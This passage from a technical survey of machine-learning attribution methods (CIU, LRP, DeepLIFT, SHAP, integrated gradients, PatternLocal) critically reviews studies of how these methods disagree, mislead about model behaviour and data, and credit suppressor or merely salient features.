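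Agreement between the tools is a poor test of correctness here because some rank features by lost accuracy and others by changes in the output. The results may also be weak evidence about CIU as Främling defines it. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues list CIU as a method without local explanations, but it was designed for single predictions. They also found that CI and CU always produced the same ranking, whereas in the Titanic example above, age has the highest CI and port of embarkation has the highest CU.

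In a dissertation, Canha compared nine methods on heart-disease data and favoured CIU because it covered more of ten desirable properties of explanations than the other methods did. That result depends on the choice of properties and how they are scored.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

CIU, LIME and most Shapley software treat the model as a black box. Two older methods for neural networks instead trace the output back through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output $f(x)$ as the "relevance" of the last unit and passes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

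$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer. Apart from any share that goes to constant terms (biases), the total stays the same from layer to layer.

If a unit's two inputs contribute +3 and −1, its output is 2. The basic rule gives the inputs scores of 3 and −1. Another rule multiplies the positive and negative shares by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the scores are 2 and 0, and with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ they are 4 and −2. All three pairs add up to 2, so the total can't be used to choose between the rules.

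LRP needs special treatment in transformers because their attention weights and normalisation depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that this breaks LRP's rule that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. Some versions of LRP for transformers therefore hold the attention weights fixed at their current values, so the scores leave out how a feature affected those weights.

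DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards but divides up the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference. The simpler of its two rules, rescale, replaces the slope at each non-linear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. This deals with saturation. In the first section's example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ changes the unit's input, $1-x$, from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients (IG). The second rule, reveal-cancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately so that effects which cancel each other remain visible.

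### Why methods for neural networks disagree

Different attribution methods often select different top features for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace most of it to differences in the reference value. They trained neural networks on artificial data in which the target was the sum of a separate effect for each feature, plus noise, so they could check each method's scores against the true effects.

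In one example, the target rises by 1 for each unit of $X_2$, and $X_2$ averages 2. The gradient is about 1 for every case. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is equivalent to basic LRP in ReLU networks, gives scores that average 2. IG scores also average about 2 when the reference is zero, but they average 0 when the reference is the feature's mean.

The main simulations used 12 features and 200 repetitions. For each feature, Koenen and Wright calculated the correlation between the scores and the true effects over 1,000 test cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did badly because a slope does not measure how much a feature contributed. DeepLIFT, IG and the Shapley-based methods did well when the features had a mean of 0 or the reference was the mean. With unscaled data and a reference of zero, the scores were less accurate, especially for non-linear effects. Basic LRP did poorly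 on non-linear effects in general.

These results support standardising features or using their means as the reference, but they are weaker evidence about how much the methods disagree in practice. Adding a constant to a feature's scores does not change their correlation with another method's scores, and changing the reference mostly adds a constant, so the correlations leave out much of the disagreement. The artificial targets also had no interactions between features. For a function that is an exact sum of separate feature effects, IG and Shapley values with the same reference are identical, so little besides the reference could cause disagreement. With interactions, they can differ even with the same reference, as in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

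Koenen and Wright also asked whether local rankings can reveal which features matter globally. They simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the target. For each test case, they took the ten features with the largest absolute scores and measured how well these matched the ten that affected the target. They then averaged the result over 1,000 cases.

Gradients now separated the real features from the useless ones almost perfectly when effects were linear, and DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based version of DeepLIFT, was the most reliable method overall. IG and DeepLIFT with a single mean reference were clearly worse, because they give a real feature a score near zero when its value is close to the mean. For example, a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 1 has a gradient of 1 in every case, but its IG score is below 0.1 in absolute size in about 8 percent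 of cases. A useless feature with a little noise in its scores can then outrank it.

Local ranks are therefore better at showing whether a feature matters than at showing which of two useful features matters more. Even this finding comes from mutually independent features. Real datasets often contain correlated features, and a network can then rely on either of two nearly identical ones.

### Tests with people

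A correct score may still not help the person reading it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021), Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, including Främling, compared CIU, LIME and SHAP on images of the gut taken by a swallowed camera capsule. Sixty people without medical training, 20 for each method, judged whether 16 images showed bleeding, first without explanations and then with them. They also judged whether each of 12 further explanations was correct.

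| Average result | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |

The figures for diagnoses do not establish Knapič and colleagues' conclusion that CIU gave better support than the other methods. None of the three methods led to a statistically significant improvement over no explanation, and the CIU group was already slightly ahead before it saw any explanations. Since everyone saw the same images twice, practice may also explain part of the gains.

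The best evidence for CIU is that its users recognised wrong explanations better than LIME's users did, with a two-sided p-value of 0.018. However, the study tested seven hypotheses, and a standard correction for that many tests would raise the value to about 0.13. The displays also differed, with LIME and CIU outlining regions in yellow and SHAP colouring regions green and red for both classes. A preference for simpler pictures could produce the same results. Participants also did not see CI and CU as separate scores, so the study did not test the feature that most distinguishes CIU from the other methods.

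The running times for CIU, SHAP and LIME are not comparable, because the researchers ran CIU in R on a laptop and the other two in Python on a computing cluster. CIU took 8.5 seconds per image, SHAP took 9.8 and LIME took 11.4. When the researchers ran LIME in R, it took nearly two minutes per image.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided differences in appearance by changing only how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people random-looking curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in class A or B. The AI was simulated, and it classified each curve by whether a hidden stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap highlighted a stretch of the same length that overlapped the real one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and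 then predicted 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the real stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100, but the evidence for a difference between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. In the two least correct conditions, nobody got more than 75 percent right, yet well over a third of these participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People's ratings of an explanation, including the satisfaction scores for CIU, are therefore weak evidence that it informed them.

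Many participants did little better than guessing even when their heatmaps were fully correct. Of the 51 people in that group, only 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the test curves, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The heatmap showed which part of a curve the AI used but not which pattern it detected there, and attribution scores share this limitation. Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so their results cannot show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none. They also tested only one kind of error, a highlighted region shifted to one side.

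Outside the laboratory, people may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) analysed 283 participants and found that they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 percent of cases.

### The methods side by side

*s-LIME* (2022) describes LIME and SHAP as complementary, because LIME approximates a slope while SHAP explains a difference from a baseline. Most methods in the table below are complementary in the same way. "Run" means computing the model's output once, and $N$ is the number of features.

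| Method | Question it answers | Range | Reference needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI | How much of the output's range can this feature cover alone? | 0 to 1 | No, but a range for the feature | About 100 runs per feature |
| CU | How good is the present value compared with the others it could take? | 0 to 1, undefined if CI is 0 | No, but a range for the feature | None beyond CI |
| Contextual influence | Is the present value better or worse than a neutral level, weighted by CI? | $-r$ to $1-r$ | A neutral value $r$ | None beyond CI |
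| Shapley value | How much does this feature add on average as features join in every order? | −1 to 1 for a probability, unlimited for a logit | A reference input or sample | $2^N$ sets if exact, or two runs per feature and sample |
| LIME | Which simple linear model best imitates the classifier near this input? | Unlimited | A way to switch features off or resample them | Often thousands of runs, plus a regression |
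| Gradient | How fast does the output change with a tiny change in the feature? | Unlimited | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | What is the average slope around this input? | Unlimited | No, but a noise level | About 50 gradients |
| IG | How much of the change from the reference builds up through this feature on a straight path? | Unlimited | A reference input | Tens to hundreds of gradients |
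| DeepLIFT | How does the change from the reference divide among the features, layer by layer? | Unlimited | A reference input | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| LRP | How does the output divide among the features, layer by layer? | Unlimited for the basic rule | Zero, by implication, for the basic rule | One forward and one backward pass |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose when this feature is shuffled? | Unlimited, with no effect at 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio | No, but data with known answers | One pass through the data per feature and shuffle |

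## Where scores mislead about what the model would do

People often use attribution scores to predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. If income has a positive score in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that earning more would help. If the pixels of a hospital's watermark on an X-ray score near 0, a doctor may conclude that the classifier ignores the watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that integrated gradients (IG), Shapley values and similar methods cannot be relied on to support such conclusions better than a coin toss would.

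### A test between two behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user picks a feature, a range around its current value, and two ways the model might behave within that range, such as its output rising or falling with income. The user must then decide which behavior is correct from the scores alone.

Any rule for choosing has two success rates. Specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" correctly, taken over all the models that rise, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" correctly, taken over all the models that fall. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. Guessing therefore always gives a sum of 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the scores can beat it:

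$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary throughout the chosen range and that the reference has some values outside it, as a black image or a training set usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units can compute such functions.

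A small example shows how the proof works. Income runs from 0 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.5, the reference is 0, and the range of interest is 0.4 to 0.6. The four models below use only income, and their outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
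| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(0.5)-f(0)$. Models A and B therefore both score +0.4, although the output rises with income in A and falls in B. If the user's rule gives the answer "falls" with probability $p$ for a score of +0.4, it is right about B with probability $p$ and about A with probability $1-p$, which sum to 1. Adding features that the model ignores doesn't change income's score, because of linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any behaviour and any score. They fix the output inside the range and adjust it outside the range until the difference from the reference has the desired size.

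This depends on where the reference is. If it were 0.4, inside the range, A would score +0.1 and B −0.1, and we could answer the question from the sign.

### Two false inferences

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it slightly would lower the output, as in model B. The sign of a score can also mislead in a linear model. In the earlier loan example, income scored −0.2 against the average applicant, although more income always raises the logit. Dividing that score by −0.05, the difference between the applicant's income and the reference, gives the weight of 4 and so the correct direction. For model B, the same division gives +0.8, the average slope between the reference and the applicant, but the slope at the applicant's own income is −1.

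A score of 0 does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, as we can see from Model C. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistaken inference in a 2021 study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's estimated survival benefit.

The plain gradient better predicts the effect of small changes. In the first section's saturated function, the gradient of 0 at $x=2$ missed the feature's contribution, but it correctly shows that raising $x$ slightly would not change the output, whereas IG's score of 1 suggests that it would. The gradient is reliable only for small enough steps, and how small depends on how sharply the model curves, which the gradient does not show.

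### How often the inferences fail

The theorem is about the worst case, so one pair of models like A and B is enough to prove it. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, using the functions $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x=1$ a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope for 25 to 50 percent of these functions, but their stated conditions do not guarantee this. For $n=2$, the rate is 31 percent if the reference is −0.87 or +0.87 with equal probability, but about 1 percent if it is always +0.87. The result holds when the reference values average 0.

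They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10 percent of the feature's range above or below its original value. They used the outputs to determine whether raising the feature increased the output on average and whether the output varied more than usual, then tried to predict both answers from the scores.

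SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they provide little evidence about whole regions.

The poor results on direction are partly due to the decision rule, which predicted a rise whenever the score exceeded a threshold, whether the feature was above or below its reference. In a linear model the score is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, which has the same sign as the weight only when the feature is above the reference. If the cases are spread evenly around the reference, the sign is right half the time. This probably also explains why IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every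 rule, including one that divides the score by $x_i-x'_i$.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a related result without choosing two behaviours in advance. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that fit the prediction to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative about a model known only to be differentiable, and SHAP scores are uninformative about a decision tree that could have any depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP scores do if the tree is shallow. Developers can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for all inputs near the one being explained. Without such limits or guarantees, Günther and colleagues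 doubt that these methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

### Whether contextual importance escapes

The theorem does not apply to contextual importance (CI), which does not satisfy completeness and is calculated by running the model on changed inputs. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, CI is 0.2 for models A, B and C and 0 for model D. CI therefore distinguishes C from D, which IG and Shapley values cannot do with a reference of 0. If the exact CI is 0, changing that feature alone within the tested range has no effect on the output. A CI of 0 estimated from samples gives less assurance that there is no effect.

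The range of values tested has to match the question. A CI computed over all incomes in the training data may be large even if no raise the applicant could plausibly get would change the output. An exact CI of 0 also doesn't show whether changing several features together would change the output, as in the OR example.

CI doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect either. Models A and B have the same CI and the same contextual utility (CU), 0.5. Contextual influence has a sign, but it can mislead in the same way as a Shapley value. Suppose a predicted risk falls steadily from 1 to 0 as income rises from 0 to 1. A person with an income of 0.2 has a CI of 1 and a CU of 0.8. With a neutral reference value of 0.5, the influence of income is +0.3, yet more income would lower the risk. Plotting the outputs used to compute CI against the feature's values would show the direction without any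 further runs of the model.

### The logical critique of Shapley values

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compare Shapley values with the minimal sufficient sets described in the section on bounded scores. Fixing the values of the features in such a set guarantees the predicted class, and removing any feature from the set loses that guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

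One of their classifiers has four binary features. It outputs 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1, and it outputs 0 otherwise. At $(0,0,0,0)$ the output is 0, and it stays 0 for any value of $x_1$ as long as the other three features stay at 0. If any one of those three can also vary, the output can change to 1. So {2,3,4} is the only minimal sufficient set, and $x_1$ is irrelevant to this prediction.

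| Feature | Relevant | Shapley value | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | No | +0.172 | 0 |
| $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, each | Yes | −0.120 | 1 |

The irrelevant feature, $x_1$, has the largest absolute Shapley value. The calculation averages over missing features, treating 0 and 1 as equally likely. Three of the 16 possible inputs produce a 1, so the average output is 3/16. Fixing $x_1$ at 0 doubles the average to 3/8, and such increases count toward the Shapley value of $x_1$.

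That credit is computed correctly. If $x_1$ were 1, the output would be 0, so the present value of $x_1$ makes an output of 1 more likely when the other features are unknown. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because $x_1$ plays no part in securing or changing the prediction of 0. Their objection is sound if the reader wants to know what this prediction depends on, but it does not refute the Shapley value as a measure of influence relative to an average input.

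They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features at each of the 16 possible inputs. In the first column of figures below, a function counts if the mismatch occurs for at least one input. The second column gives the share of all predictions where it occurs, calculated from their counts.

| Mismatch | Functions affected | Predictions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
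| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The figures are much smaller for single predictions than for functions, except in the first row. Trained classifiers are also not drawn at random from all possible functions, so their rates may differ. But the problem extends beyond four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

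*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a simple example of a relevant feature that scores 0. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. At $(1,1)$, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 0.25 even though changing it has no effect while $x_1=1$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous function of two real-valued features with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on yes/no inputs or sudden jumps in the output.

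### Changing the value function

In the 2023 papers, the researchers attributed the problem to using Shapley values for explainability at all. By 2024 they had traced it to SHAP's value function $v(S)$, the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Létoffé and colleagues noted, when they adapted power indices to classifiers, that this function does not account for whether a feature is critical to a sufficient set.

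Their repair keeps Shapley's formula but sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ then score 1/3 each and $x_1$ scores 0. The resulting score, the Shapley-Shubik index, is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. For class predictions, though, it ignores changes in probability that don't change the class. A feature that can lower an approval probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but can never help change the decision, is irrelevant by this definition.

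Checking sufficiency can take a lot of computation. The 2024 paper proves that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently. It also tries a faster alternative, which runs the SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 predictions, and the modified version never did. But for a classifier that already outputs only 0 or 1, this change can at most reverse the signs of the exact scores, so it would not help in the four-feature example.

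*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores. For complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample. If the sample is the training data and no other row has exactly the applicant's income, income alone will count as sufficient. Treating similar incomes as equal reduces this problem, but the user then has to decide how close two incomes must be to count as equal.

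The 2026 overview compares the top-five rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. The overview reports "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for iris but fair for most of the larger datasets. Low overlap shows that the two definitions pick out different features, and the choice between them still depends on the user's question. nuSHAP was also faster on the digit images, taking 49 seconds per image compared with 281 for SHAP.

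### A causal test inside a language model

Researchers also score features inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP ranks these features by their effect on the language model's output. The study used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 32,768 features from one of its middle layers.

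They first trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They scored the features for each probe and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much more strongly it favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

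The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects. The size column ignores plus and minus signs, which the direction column keeps. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score | Probe | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and IG (identical here) | Linear | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP | Neural | 0.28* | −0.16 |
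| IG | Neural | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times difference from the reference | Neural | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Size of the probe's weights | Neural | −0.01 | None, because unsigned |

SHAP was modestly useful for ranking features by the size of their effect, but the linear probe's raw weights predicted the direction of the effect much better. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than they did with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them accurately describes the model.

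For the linear probe, sampling error explains the failure on direction. A feature's averaged score is $w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is its mean over the 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over 100 reference sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both samples at random from the same collection of reviews, so the two means differ only by sampling error. The sign of that difference is more or less random, which makes the sign of the score more or less random too. The raw weight isn't multiplied by this difference, so it keeps the direction.

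Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features in 100 sentences. For the linear probe, the average correlation for direction was 0.14 with the sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.31 with the averaged ones. Even 0.14 is low. SHAP describes a linear probe exactly, so the correlation is probably low because the scores explain the probe while the test measures GPT-2. A feature may be a good sign of a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 predicts next.

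Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create known changes in sentiment. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP could pick out the features whose activity had changed. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the probe weights and 0.5 for guessing. When they deleted the only sentiment word, SHAP's AUC fell to 0.52. They suggest that this is because deleting a word makes small changes to many features. These results come from one model, one layer and one task, so they may not hold for larger language models.

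### Running the model on changed inputs

Many what-if questions can be answered more directly by changing the input and running the model again. To find out whether an extra 5,000 euros of income would get an applicant the loan, the bank can add that amount to the applicant's income and run the model once more. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues computed the correct answers with 20 runs per feature, or 200 runs for ten features. By comparison, their SHAP settings for tabular data, with 500 sets of features and 100 reference cases, imply about 50,000 runs per prediction.

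It takes more runs to establish that no change within a range matters, because the model may react only in a small part of it. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs. Suppose that the range has width $\delta$, that the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere inside it, and that the model's slope never exceeds $L$. The output then differs from its present value for a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point, which is a share $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of the range. If the user tries $n$ random values, the probability of noticing a change is at least

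$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

A feature with no effect never changes the output, so there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, the share is 40 percent, and the probability of detecting the change in five runs is 92 percent. The steep sigmoid in the section on bounded scores has a maximum slope of 5, which reduces the share to 8 percent, and reaching the same probability takes 31 runs.

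The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same range, change and maximum slope of 1, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that finding an effect with a probability above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs. The maximum slope of a trained network is seldom known, and a cautious estimate raises the number further. A user who can name the changes that matter, such as deleting the whole watermark, needs only one run for each.

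## Where scores mislead about the data and the world

Running a model on changed inputs shows how the model behaves, but doctors and scientists often want to know which features carry information about the disease or outcome that the model predicts. An attribution score can describe the model correctly and still be misleading about how informative a feature is.

### A feature that only cancels noise

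Take two sensors on a patient's head. The first sits over the region where seizures start and records the seizure signal $s$ plus background noise $d$. The second sits over a healthy region and records only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses these formulas to show that the model's weights, 1 and −1, make both features look equally important.

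Contextual importance (CI) does the same when the features have equal ranges. If both can vary from $-a$ to $a$, the output can vary from $-2a$ to $2a$. Either feature alone covers half of that range, so each has a CI of 0.5. Using ranges from the data changes the scores but doesn't remove the problem. If $s$ and $d$ both lie between −1 and 1, $x_1$ has a CI of 0.67 and $x_2$ has a CI of 0.33. The problem also occurs with realistic inputs. When $x_1$ is 0, $x_2$ can still take any value from −1 to 1, because the signal can exactly cancel the noise.

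The next table gives the scores for a patient with $s=1$ and $d=2$, whose readings are 3 and 2. It assumes that $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| CI, equal ranges | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) or Shapley value, reference of zeros | +3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, missing features inferred from those present | +1.25 | −0.25 |
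| Permutation importance, squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row gives the noise sensor a 0. The other scores are not mistakes, since the model does subtract $x_2$. But most of them compare values of $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays fixed, whereas a rise of 1 in the noise raises both readings by 1 and leaves the output the same.

### Which methods credit suppressors

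*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier proofs that most popular methods share this behaviour. A 2018 analysis showed that gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduce to the weights in a linear model. A 2023 analysis added Shapley values, LIME, IG, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the input that would alter the output, to the list. CI is not on the list, but the calculation above shows that it behaves the same way.

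In one example from Haufe and colleagues, the class is −1 or 1, $x_1$ is the class plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have a correlation of $c$. The best linear model gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ for every 1 it gives $x_1$. Haufe and colleagues point out that this weight can be arbitrarily large. That is partly because of units, since recording $x_2$ on a smaller scale raises its weight. The typical size of $x_2$'s contribution, relative to that of $x_1$, is $c\,s_1/\sqrt{1+s_1^2}$. This ratio is always below 1 but can come close, reaching 0.85 when $c=0.9$ and $s_1=3$.

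Age can play this role in medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets a nonzero attribution score. A doctor who knows the disease is unrelated to age may then reject a sound model.

Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property, and argue that people assume a method has it whenever they use its scores to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new disease markers or choose treatments. The usual removal tests cannot detect violations. Removing $x_2$ makes the seizure model worse, so a method does better on these tests if it gives $x_2$ a high score.

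### Correcting the scores with the training data

A remedy from 2014, the Pattern method, works for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, as in the last row of the table. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extended it to non-linear models in a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then computes this linear model's output $\tilde y$ for nearby training cases and scores each feature by

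$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate.

Their proof that the suppressor's score is 0 in a three-feature example uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which differ from those among nearby cases. For the two sensors, with $\lambda=0$, the whole dataset gives scores of 1 and 0. When the cases are weighted by distance, using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores become 0.67 and −0.33. As the neighbourhood becomes very narrow, they approach 0.5 and −0.5, and the correction disappears. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to show how the features vary together, but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

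Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images in which small block shapes determined the class, so they knew which pixels mattered. In half of the test conditions they smoothed the background noise, which turned background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on both non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate over smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better.

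Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the distance between each method's scores and the true lesions, first for all regions of the scan and then for regions scoring above 0.9. Lower distances are better.

| Method | All regions | Regions above 0.9 | Share of score outside lesions, regions above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
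| IG | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal improved on LIME throughout but beat IG on only one of the three measures, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms existing methods" is too strong. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings to match the known answers, which nobody has for real data.

### Visible features and useful features

A suppressor at least helps the model, but Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a feature can get a high score mainly because it stands out in the image. They were responding to a well-known 2019 case in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a classifier of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and many researchers took the heatmap as evidence that attribution methods can reveal such shortcuts.

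Clark and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. They added a translucent watermark to the training images in two of three conditions and trained 25 networks per condition. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on 50% of each | Tested without watermarks |
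|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a clue, and they did much worse when it stopped being one. If scores reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in these networks than in the others.

It did not. The study covered IG, Gradient SHAP (a relative of IG with sampled references), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the pixels. For each image, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three conditions, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending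 on the method, while whether it had been a clue or noise in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

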